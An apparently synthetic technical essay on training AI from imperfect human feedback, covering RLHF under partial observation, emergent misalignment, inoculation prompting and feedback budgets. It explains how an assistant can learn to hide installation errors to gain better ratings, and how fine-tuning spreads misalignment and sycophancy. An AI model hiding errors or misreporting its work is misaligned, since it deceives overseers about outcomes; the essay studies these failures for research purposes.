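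D-REX assumes that adding more noise to the clone's actions makes it perform worse. Pan and colleagues object that this may not hold in more complex tasks. Even when it holds, a bias shared by all the demonstrators is a problem. If every driver takes bends too fast, so will the clone, and the runs with the least noise will contain the most fast cornering. D-REX would then treat fast cornering as a sign of quality and might push the policy to go even faster. A person ranking the runs could prevent this, but only if they didn't also consider that speed acceptable.

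A better algorithm would not avoid this problem. Brown, Goo and Niekum cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that, without further assumptions, nobody can recover an imperfect demonstrator's reward from behaviour alone, because different combinations of goals and flaws produce the same actions.

### What the evaluator can't see

Sometimes people judge well but don't see everything that happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses RLHF when the evaluator sees only part of each episode. Its main example is a software assistant that installs a program and can hide error messages from the evaluator, who reads the log afterwards.

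Suppose half of all installations fail, whatever the assistant does. A success is worth 10 points, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −6 because the user has more trouble fixing it. Skipping the installation is worth 0. Skipping and hidden failures both leave an empty log, so an evaluator who believes that one empty log in five comes from a hidden failure will value an empty log at −1.2.

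| Assistant's policy | True average value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 2.0 | 4.4 |

RLHF would therefore train the assistant to hide errors unless the evaluator suspected that more than five in six empty logs came from hidden failures. Lang and colleagues call this problem *deceptive inflation*, in which the policy gets a better rating by making people overestimate its results more.

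An evaluator who is too suspicious creates the opposite problem. If a successful installation normally leaves no message, and the evaluator assumes that no message means no work was done, the assistant will learn to produce long, unwanted logs. This is *overjustification*, in which the policy does worse at the task to keep people from underestimating it. Lang and colleagues prove that if the best-rated policy isn't truly optimal, and the optimal one isn't best-rated, the best-rated policy must show at least one of these two failures. The proof assumes that each episode always produces the same log. The same problem affects DPO.

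Standard RLHF learns how good an episode looks. For an episode that leaves log $o$, it recovers

$$G_{\text{obs}} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim B(\cdot\mid o)}\big[G(\tau)\big]$$

where $G(\tau)$ is the true value of episode $\tau$, and $B(\tau\mid o)$ is the probability that the evaluator gives to $\tau$ after reading the log. Two episodes with the same log must get the same score. The developer could record every possible episode a million times, giving perfect coverage of states and actions, and the labels would still not separate the two.

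Knowing what the evaluator believes would help, but it may not be enough. Suppose a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, and the evaluator considers both cases equally likely. The labels then determine only the average value of the two successes. If that average is 10, both could be worth 10, but the success without hiding could also be worth 0 and the one with hiding 20, which would make hiding errors look better. Lang and colleagues proved that such ambiguity can remain even with unlimited comparisons and a perfect model of the evaluator. In four small simulated tests, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that knew the evaluator's beliefs found it in three, once by luck.

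The remedy is to let evaluators see more. A developer could pay for full inspection of some episodes or let evaluators question the system about what it did. In the example, checking whether the program runs would be more useful than adding thousands of log files.

### Flawed examples with distant effects

In the simplest form of offline reinforcement learning, each action in each state has its own reward estimate. Recording a bad action with its low reward lowers only the estimate for that action in that state, so in theory this does no harm. But a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, and training it on flawed examples of one task can change its behaviour on others.

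Betley and colleagues discovered an unusually severe case in 2025, called *emergent misalignment*. After they fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user, the models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Other researchers have found the same effect with other data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%.

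Researchers disagree about why the effect spreads. One explanation is that the model takes on a generally malicious persona. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute this and argue that the spread depends on how similar a prompt is to the flawed training data. Before any harmful training, they measured how far each test prompt was from that data in the model's internal representation. Prompts closer to the data later produced worse answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They calculated this from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, using whichever layer of the network gave the best result, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate.

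Flawed examples written as requests for advice led to significantly more misaligned answers than the same content written as code. Flaws can spread just as well through the same kind of generalisation that let good ethical advice improve Claude's behaviour in situations missing from its training data.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the reported rate of the effect can shift substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold, and that a single rate doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

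### Does it help to label the bad examples?

A low reward trains a model to make an action less likely. In ordinary next-token training, however, a written warning only becomes part of the state, and the model still learns to produce whatever follows it.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on insecure code, with and without explicit warnings not to use it. The model produced insecure code in 16.7% of tests before training, 83.3% after training without warnings, and 76.7% after training with them. These percentages are all multiples of one thirtieth, so the difference between the two kinds of training may be as small as two answers out of 30, and the experiment could easily have missed a real but modest benefit. The model trained with warnings also wrote a warning every time, so it had learned to reproduce the label along with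 the bad code.

A larger experiment with factual claims had a similar result. *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models on documents that described invented events while repeatedly warning that the descriptions were false. A 397-billion-parameter Qwen model's average rate of belief in the claims rose from 2.5% to 88.6%, nearly as high as the 92.4% it reached when trained on documents without the warnings. Yet models recognised the claims as false when the same documents were in the prompt.

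Giving the bad behaviour an innocent explanation seemed more promising. In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but had users request it for a legitimate purpose, and the models didn't become broadly misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues retested this remedy and two others, then added questions whose wording or format resembled the training data. The table shows rates of misaligned answers.

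| Remedy and model | Ordinary questions | Questions resembling the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate purpose stated, GPT-4.1 | near zero | 7.1% |
| Insecure code only 20% of the data, GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 10,000 ordinary chats afterwards, GPT-4o | near zero | 0.4% |

All three remedies worked on ordinary questions, and the later training nearly eliminated the problem on other questions too. But mixing in good data mostly taught the model in which contexts to behave well. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, so a developer who tested only ordinary questions would have missed the problem. The result for a stated purpose also varied between models, since GPT-4o showed almost no misalignment in either condition.

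*Inoculation prompting* is a related remedy. The developer adds an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour or explains it, then removes the instruction before using the model. This often suppresses the behaviour in ordinary use, but Dubiński and colleagues found that the behaviour could return under harmless instructions with similar wording, and even under instructions with the opposite meaning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word as the label, which should have been easier to keep separate from ordinary language, but related cues still brought the behaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the strongest cues were those with internal representations closest to the original instruction's.

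The source of the examples matters here too. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers under an inoculating instruction. When another model had written the answers, repeating the instruction later produced misaligned replies 21.6% of the time. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the rate was 11.6%, and similar or opposite instructions no longer had an effect. Such on-policy data also helped a DeepSeek model, but not a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

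## Spending a budget for demonstrations and comparisons

A developer who collects human feedback decides which situations to include, who or what acts in them, who judges the results, and how often to collect again with a newer model. Each decision mainly affects one or two properties of the data:

| Decision | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|
| Prompts, or a robot's starting positions | Coverage of situations |
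| Source of the responses | Coverage of responses, and closeness to the current policy |
| Annotators | Accuracy of the labels |
| Number of collection rounds | Closeness to the current policy |

### Ten thousand comparisons

Suppose a developer can pay for 10,000 comparisons to train a chatbot's reward model. Questions about medicines will make up 20% of the chatbot's use but only 1% of the public prompts the developer plans to label, so the ratio of use to data for these questions is 20. If the developer gives them 10% of the labels instead, the ratio falls to 2. The table shows an error bound that grows as $\sqrt{C/N}$, where $C$ is this ratio and $N$ is the total number of comparisons. The bound leaves out constants, so the entries are useful only relative to one another.

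| Labels for medical questions | Ratio of use to data | Bound with perfect labels | Bound with 20% random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 20 | 0.045 | 0.075 |
| 1,000 (10%) | 2 | 0.014 | 0.024 |
| 2,000 (20%) | 1 | 0.010 | 0.017 |

Moving 900 labels to the medical questions cuts the bound by more than two thirds. Without moving them, the developer would need 100,000 comparisons to reach the same bound.

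The last column assumes that annotators randomly pick the wrong response 20% of the time. This shrinks every measured preference to 60% of its true size and multiplies the bound by 1/0.6. The bound is still smaller for the plan with 1,000 error-prone medical labels than for the plan with 100 perfect ones. The random error rate would have to reach about 34% for the two bounds to be equal.

Apart from a few repeats to check the annotators, the developer would do better to label new pairs than to buy three labels for each pair and take the majority. Majority votes lower the error rate from 20% to 10.4%, but the money would cover only 3,333 pairs instead of 10,000. For detecting small preferences, those 3,333 majority votes are as useful as about 2,100 perfect labels, while 10,000 single labels are as useful as 3,600.

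None of this corrects errors that annotators share, such as a common preference for confident but wrong answers about medicines.

The ratio for the worst-covered class can exaggerate the overall problem, because it ignores how well the data cover everything else. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, use an average instead:

$$C_{\text{prompt}} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{labelled prompts}}\left[\left(\frac{\text{share of use}}{\text{share of labels}}\right)^2\right]}$$

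In the example, this falls from 2.16 to 1.05 when medical questions go from 1% to 10% of the labels. At 20% it falls only slightly further, to 1, so most of the benefit comes from fixing the severe shortage.

Their bound multiplies $C_{\text{prompt}}$ by a similar coefficient for responses, which measures how far the trained policy has moved from the responses that people judged. The product limits how much the reward model's typical error can grow in use, so if the prompt coefficient is 2 and the response coefficient is 3, the error can grow at most sixfold. New prompts would reduce the prompt coefficient, and fresh responses from the current model would reduce the response coefficient.

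The same analysis covers how many responses to sample per prompt when a reward model will score them. If every response takes the same amount of compute, the bound on sampling error is lowest with one response per prompt. With 10,000 responses, the bound is 50% larger for four responses to each of 2,500 prompts than for one response to each of 10,000 prompts. But if processing a long prompt takes eight times as much compute as generating a response, four responses per prompt is best. The analysis doesn't give a rule for how many human labels to buy.

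The worked budget treats medical questions as unrelated to the rest, but training on one kind of prompt often affects others. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, measured this for demonstrations. The developers fine-tuned an earlier model on a base set of 100,000 examples, then repeated the training with one category of data added. These are some of the resulting test scores:

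| Training data | Following precise instructions | Competition maths | School arithmetic | Coding | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base set | 61.7 | 6.6 | 30.1 | 23.2 | 5.8 |
| Plus instruction following | 74.1 | 7.9 | 42.2 | 14.6 | 5.5 |
| Plus maths | 54.0 | 14.2 | 39.7 | 18.3 | 5.4 |
| Plus real user chats | 59.7 | 6.9 | 32.2 | 23.2 | 19.2 |

Each category helped most on its own kind of task, as we would expect if coverage matters. Instruction-following data also improved arithmetic but hurt coding. Each addition made the dataset larger, so a developer who had to remove other examples to make room could see bigger losses.

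### Demonstrations or comparisons?

In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) studied how to divide a budget between demonstrations and data for a later stage of DPO or reinforcement learning. They tested models of up to 14 billion parameters on maths, instruction following, summarisation and helpfulness, mostly with budgets of up to 15,000 examples. For each budget, they tried spending 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% on demonstrations.

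A wide range of splits between demonstrations and comparisons worked nearly as well as the best one. With models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, the splits that scored within 10% of the best covered 55% to 75% of the possible range on most tasks. A span of more than half the range must include its midpoint, so an even split is a reasonable default for a developer who can accept a score up to 10% below the best. With very little data, the best split leans towards demonstrations, according to earlier work by Raghavendra and colleagues that the researchers cite.

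For a more precise answer, they propose a trial on a small model:

1. Train the smallest model in the family with each of the five splits, using the full budget each time.
2. Keep the splits that come within 5% to 10% of the best score.
3. Use the middle of that range for the large model.

In their existing runs, which went from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, this choice met a 5% tolerance on the larger model in 94.3% of cases and a 10% tolerance in 97.1%.

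The trial saves computing but not annotation. To test both extremes of a 10,000-example budget, the developer must already have 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons. The researchers estimate that training costs at most 0.03 cents per example, while a human annotation costs 50 cents to a dollar. The trial is therefore most useful to a developer who has old data from a similar task or can generate labels cheaply with a model.

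Demonstrations usually cost more than comparisons. When Wang and colleagues made them two, five or ten times as expensive, the range of good budget splits generally became wider. But every experiment tested models on the same kind of task they were trained on, so the results don't show which split better prepares a model for unfamiliar situations.

### Whose responses?

Early RLHF pipelines relied on people to compare responses, but several recent open ones use models instead. The preference data for Olmo 3's chat model have about 260,000 prompts. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that 125,000 of the pairs have no judge, because a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote every preferred response and a 0.6-billion-parameter one every rejected response. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs, and the remaining 10,000 are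 multi-turn conversations.

The Olmo 3 developers found that further fine-tuning their reasoning model on the large Qwen model's reasoning made it worse. When they used such reasoning as the preferred side of a DPO pair, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on the 2025 AIME maths competition rose from 57.6% to 62.7%, although its instruction following slipped from 77.9% to 75.9%. For the chat model, they first tried a stronger judge and newer models to write the responses, but this brought no improvement and even did harm. They also had to tune the amount of preference data, since stopping early gave better results.

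Other decisions rested on judgement or convenience. The developers filtered the preferred responses but not the rejected ones, because they suspected that an incorrect rejected response might provide a useful contrast. They used experiments with short answers to choose prompts for the reasoning model, because long reasoning is expensive to generate.

Two other recent reports describe choices about preference data without isolating their effects. *Jais 2* (2026) describes a family of Arabic-centred models whose developers took public preference collections and regenerated the prompts as better instructions. DPO improved instruction following in English and Arabic, but that gain came from the whole stage, so it's unclear whether the new prompts contributed. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes separate preference datasets for models of 8 and 32 billion parameters. That may keep each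 dataset suited to its model, but the decision isn't evidence that a shared dataset would have been worse.

Pairing a large model with a small one is cheap, and Geng and colleagues found that it could match the original Tülu 3 data. But when *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tried five such pairs as sources of training data for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average gain over seven benchmarks was 0.55 points, compared with 3.18 from an existing preference dataset built for OLMo 2. According to *Olmo 3*, the OLMo 2 pipeline drew its responses from a diverse pool of models and used an AI judge. A single pair of models may therefore provide too few kinds of contrast, although the judge could also account for some of the difference.

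The shortcut can also teach a consistent, unintended bias. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model became more than twice as likely to agree with users sycophantically after DPO, and later reinforcement learning did not undo this. Training only on the GPT-judged pairs produced less sycophancy than training only on the large-over-small pairs. Maths and coding benchmarks would not have revealed the problem.

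### How many rounds?

Having labellers compare responses from a newer model keeps the comparisons close to what the policy now produces, which is why on-policy data often help. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic updated its preference models and policies about once a week with fresh human feedback. Meta also collected comparisons in weekly batches for Llama 2 in 2023, using responses from its recent models.

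Anthropic's collection also deliberately over-represented difficult prompts. As *Constitutional AI* (2022) explains, crowdworkers judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and for harmlessness they wrote prompts intended to provoke bad responses. Ordinary users send few such prompts, so if the sample had matched normal use, very little of the budget would have gone to them. A model trained on both kinds of data was significantly more harmless than one trained on helpfulness data alone.

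Extra rounds are less useful if every batch comes from the same narrow set of responses. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, prove a limit for a standard iterative method that allows circular preferences. With $n$ comparisons in each of $T$ rounds and a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, there is a problem on which the policy stays at least a fixed distance from its goal, with probability at least $1-\delta$, whenever

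$$4n(T+1) \le \delta\, e^{1/(4\beta)}$$

The left side depends on the total number of comparisons and barely on how many rounds the developer divides them into. With 10,000 comparisons and $\delta = 0.1$, the limit applies once $\beta$ is below about 0.019. The policy is then too unlikely to write the responses it needs to learn about.

Their remedy takes one response in each pair from a second policy, trained to reach poorly covered parts of the problem. With the same amount of compute, a practical version produced a better Llama 3 8B model than the other methods they tested. A developer who plans several rounds should therefore reserve part of each batch for responses that the current model would rarely write.

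### Letting an algorithm choose the pairs

Active selection means choosing which pairs to label by how much each label would add to the existing data. Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*, use it to fill gaps in a fixed dataset. They describe each response by a list of features, such as the numbers in a language model's final layers, and assume that a person's score for a response is a weighted sum of those features. Their method first pools comparisons from annotators with similar preferences. It then chooses new pairs as follows:

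1. For each labelled pair, subtract one response's features from the other's. Call the difference $z$.
2. Add up the information in these differences in a matrix, $M = cI + \sum zz^\top$, where $c$ is a small constant and $I$ is the identity matrix.
3. Among the available pairs, pick the one with the largest $\sqrt{z^\top M^{-1}z}$. This is the pair whose difference the existing data cover least.
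4. Ask the person which response is better, add the pair to $M$ and re-estimate the feature weights.
5. Repeat until the budget runs out.

Suppose responses differ only in length and accuracy. The existing data contain 900 pairs that differ by one unit in length and 4 that differ by one unit in accuracy. If we ignore $c$, another length pair scores $1/\sqrt{900} = 0.03$ and another accuracy pair scores $1/\sqrt{4} = 0.5$, so the algorithm picks the accuracy pair. After 100 such choices, the score for accuracy falls to 0.1. If the developer had instead added 100 random pairs in the old proportions, probably none of them would have differed in accuracy.

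The researchers tested the method on Reddit summaries with real human preferences, starting with 20% of the data and adding 500 selected comparisons. The resulting policy's shortfall was 57.5% smaller than with randomly chosen pairs. On synthetic data, it was 18.0% smaller. *Offline Preference Learning with Clustering and Active Data-Augmentation*, a conference version by the same researchers, reports an improvement of at least 57.5% over other methods, which doesn't match the 18.0% result on synthetic data.

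These figures compare errors at an equal number of labels. As a rough guide, if the shortfall shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labels, random selection would need about 5.5 times as many labels to reach the same error on the Reddit data, and 1.5 times as many on the synthetic data. The experiment scored responses with a simple weighted sum instead of training a language model, and it estimated the best policy from the full dataset because nobody knew the annotators' true preferences.

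Results with actual language models are less encouraging. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO. Their active method picked the prompts on which the model was least certain, then the response pairs with the largest gap in the model's own implied rewards. It did not consistently outperform random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long.

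Liu and colleagues started with a lopsided dataset that had specific gaps to fill, whereas Oh and colleagues drew every candidate from the current model, so even random pairs were varied and relevant. Oh and colleagues' method also looked for uncertainty and large differences in reward rather than poorly covered features. The clearest use for active selection is therefore to repair an old dataset, especially when a human label costs much more than the computing needed to select examples.

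Active selection's other benefit was that it sometimes prevented a drop in scores on general benchmarks. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and two of the judges, random selection lowered average scores by 10 to 12 points, while active selection left them almost unchanged. The random runs varied widely, which suggests that a few of them collapsed. The differences were much smaller with the stronger models.

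### Who should judge?

For tasks that anyone can see and understand, experts may be more useful as teachers than as annotators. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, hired about 100 crowdworkers with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning to compare clips of simulated robots, games and driving. They wrote five worked examples for each task and discarded labels from workers who did poorly on a small set already labeled by experts. On a left-turn driving task, both steps improved accuracy, and the final labels agreed with the experts' 98% of the time.

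Yuan and colleagues also compared the crowd's labels with labels that a program computed from each task's reward function. Across three driving tasks, policies trained on the crowd's labels succeeded 71% of the time on average, compared with 63% for the program's labels and 70% for a hand-designed reward with eight components. Most of the crowd's advantage over the program came from the left-turn task, where success was 70% compared with 52%. On a set of simulated walking robots, the two kinds of label worked about equally well with the most reliable learning method. They suggest that the program's labels were too short-sighted, while people considered the whole clip. Each result comes from only three training runs.

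Five worked examples can show a crowdworker what a safe left turn looks like, but they can't teach pharmacology. The main danger with the medical questions in the 10,000-comparison budget is an error that most laypeople share. The developer should pay a pharmacist to label those questions, even if the fee buys far fewer labels, and use the crowd for questions about tone or clarity.

AI judges shift the balance further because they are cheap. Wang and colleagues put synthetic annotation at about a tenth of a cent per example, at least 500 times cheaper than a human label. If a person errs at random 20% of the time and an AI judge errs at random 40% of the time, the judge's labels retain a third as much of the true preference, so the developer needs nine times as many. These would still cost less than a fiftieth as much as the human labels, so random errors alone are a poor reason to pay for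 human labels.

Human labels are worth more when the AI judge makes consistent mistakes that people would catch. Oh and colleagues found that some policies won over 90% of comparisons scored by a weak judge, while their accuracy on general benchmarks fell by more than 10 points.

A sensible compromise is to let an AI judge label most pairs and have people audit a sample. Auditing 400 randomly chosen pairs would cost $200 to $400 at the prices above, and would let the developer estimate the judge's rate of agreement with careful people to within about 5 percentage points. But only about 80 of those pairs would be medical questions, and the judge's mistakes might be concentrated there. The audit should therefore take a separate sample from each important class, using specialists where needed.

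### When to pay for a few experts

Collecting broad data from weaker demonstrators is a poor use of the budget when one mistake ends the task. For example, a surgical robot might have to guide a catheter through 50 junctions, each a critical state where a wrong move causes injury and stops the procedure. An expert who makes the right move 99.9% of the time would complete 95% of procedures, while a novice who is right 97% of the time would complete only 22%.

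In this task, the expert's data have better coverage as well as better actions. Out of 1,000 attempts, the expert reaches the last junction about 950 times and the novice about 225 times. The novice's failures add no recoveries, because recovery is impossible. Premise (2), that imperfect demonstrators record the needed states and good actions in them, therefore fails for the later junctions unless the developer collects a great many novice attempts. No hospital would allow that, because nearly four in five of those attempts would injure a patient.

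The case for experts is weaker if mistakes are dangerous but reversible, because a developer can record drivers recovering from mistakes on an empty test track instead of a public road. Simulators serve the same purpose for robots, and disposable copies of a computer system serve it for software agents that might delete files. Experts can also label recordings of near misses, which adds the unfamiliar states without anyone repeating the danger.

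If none of these options is available, the developer can buy expert demonstrations from a narrow range of conditions and restrict the system to that range. The catheter robot might operate only on patients whose anatomy resembles that in the data, and return control to the surgeon when a scan looks unfamiliar. The developer would then put the money saved on broad collection towards detecting unfamiliar cases, because the robot's safety would depend on recognising them before it acts.
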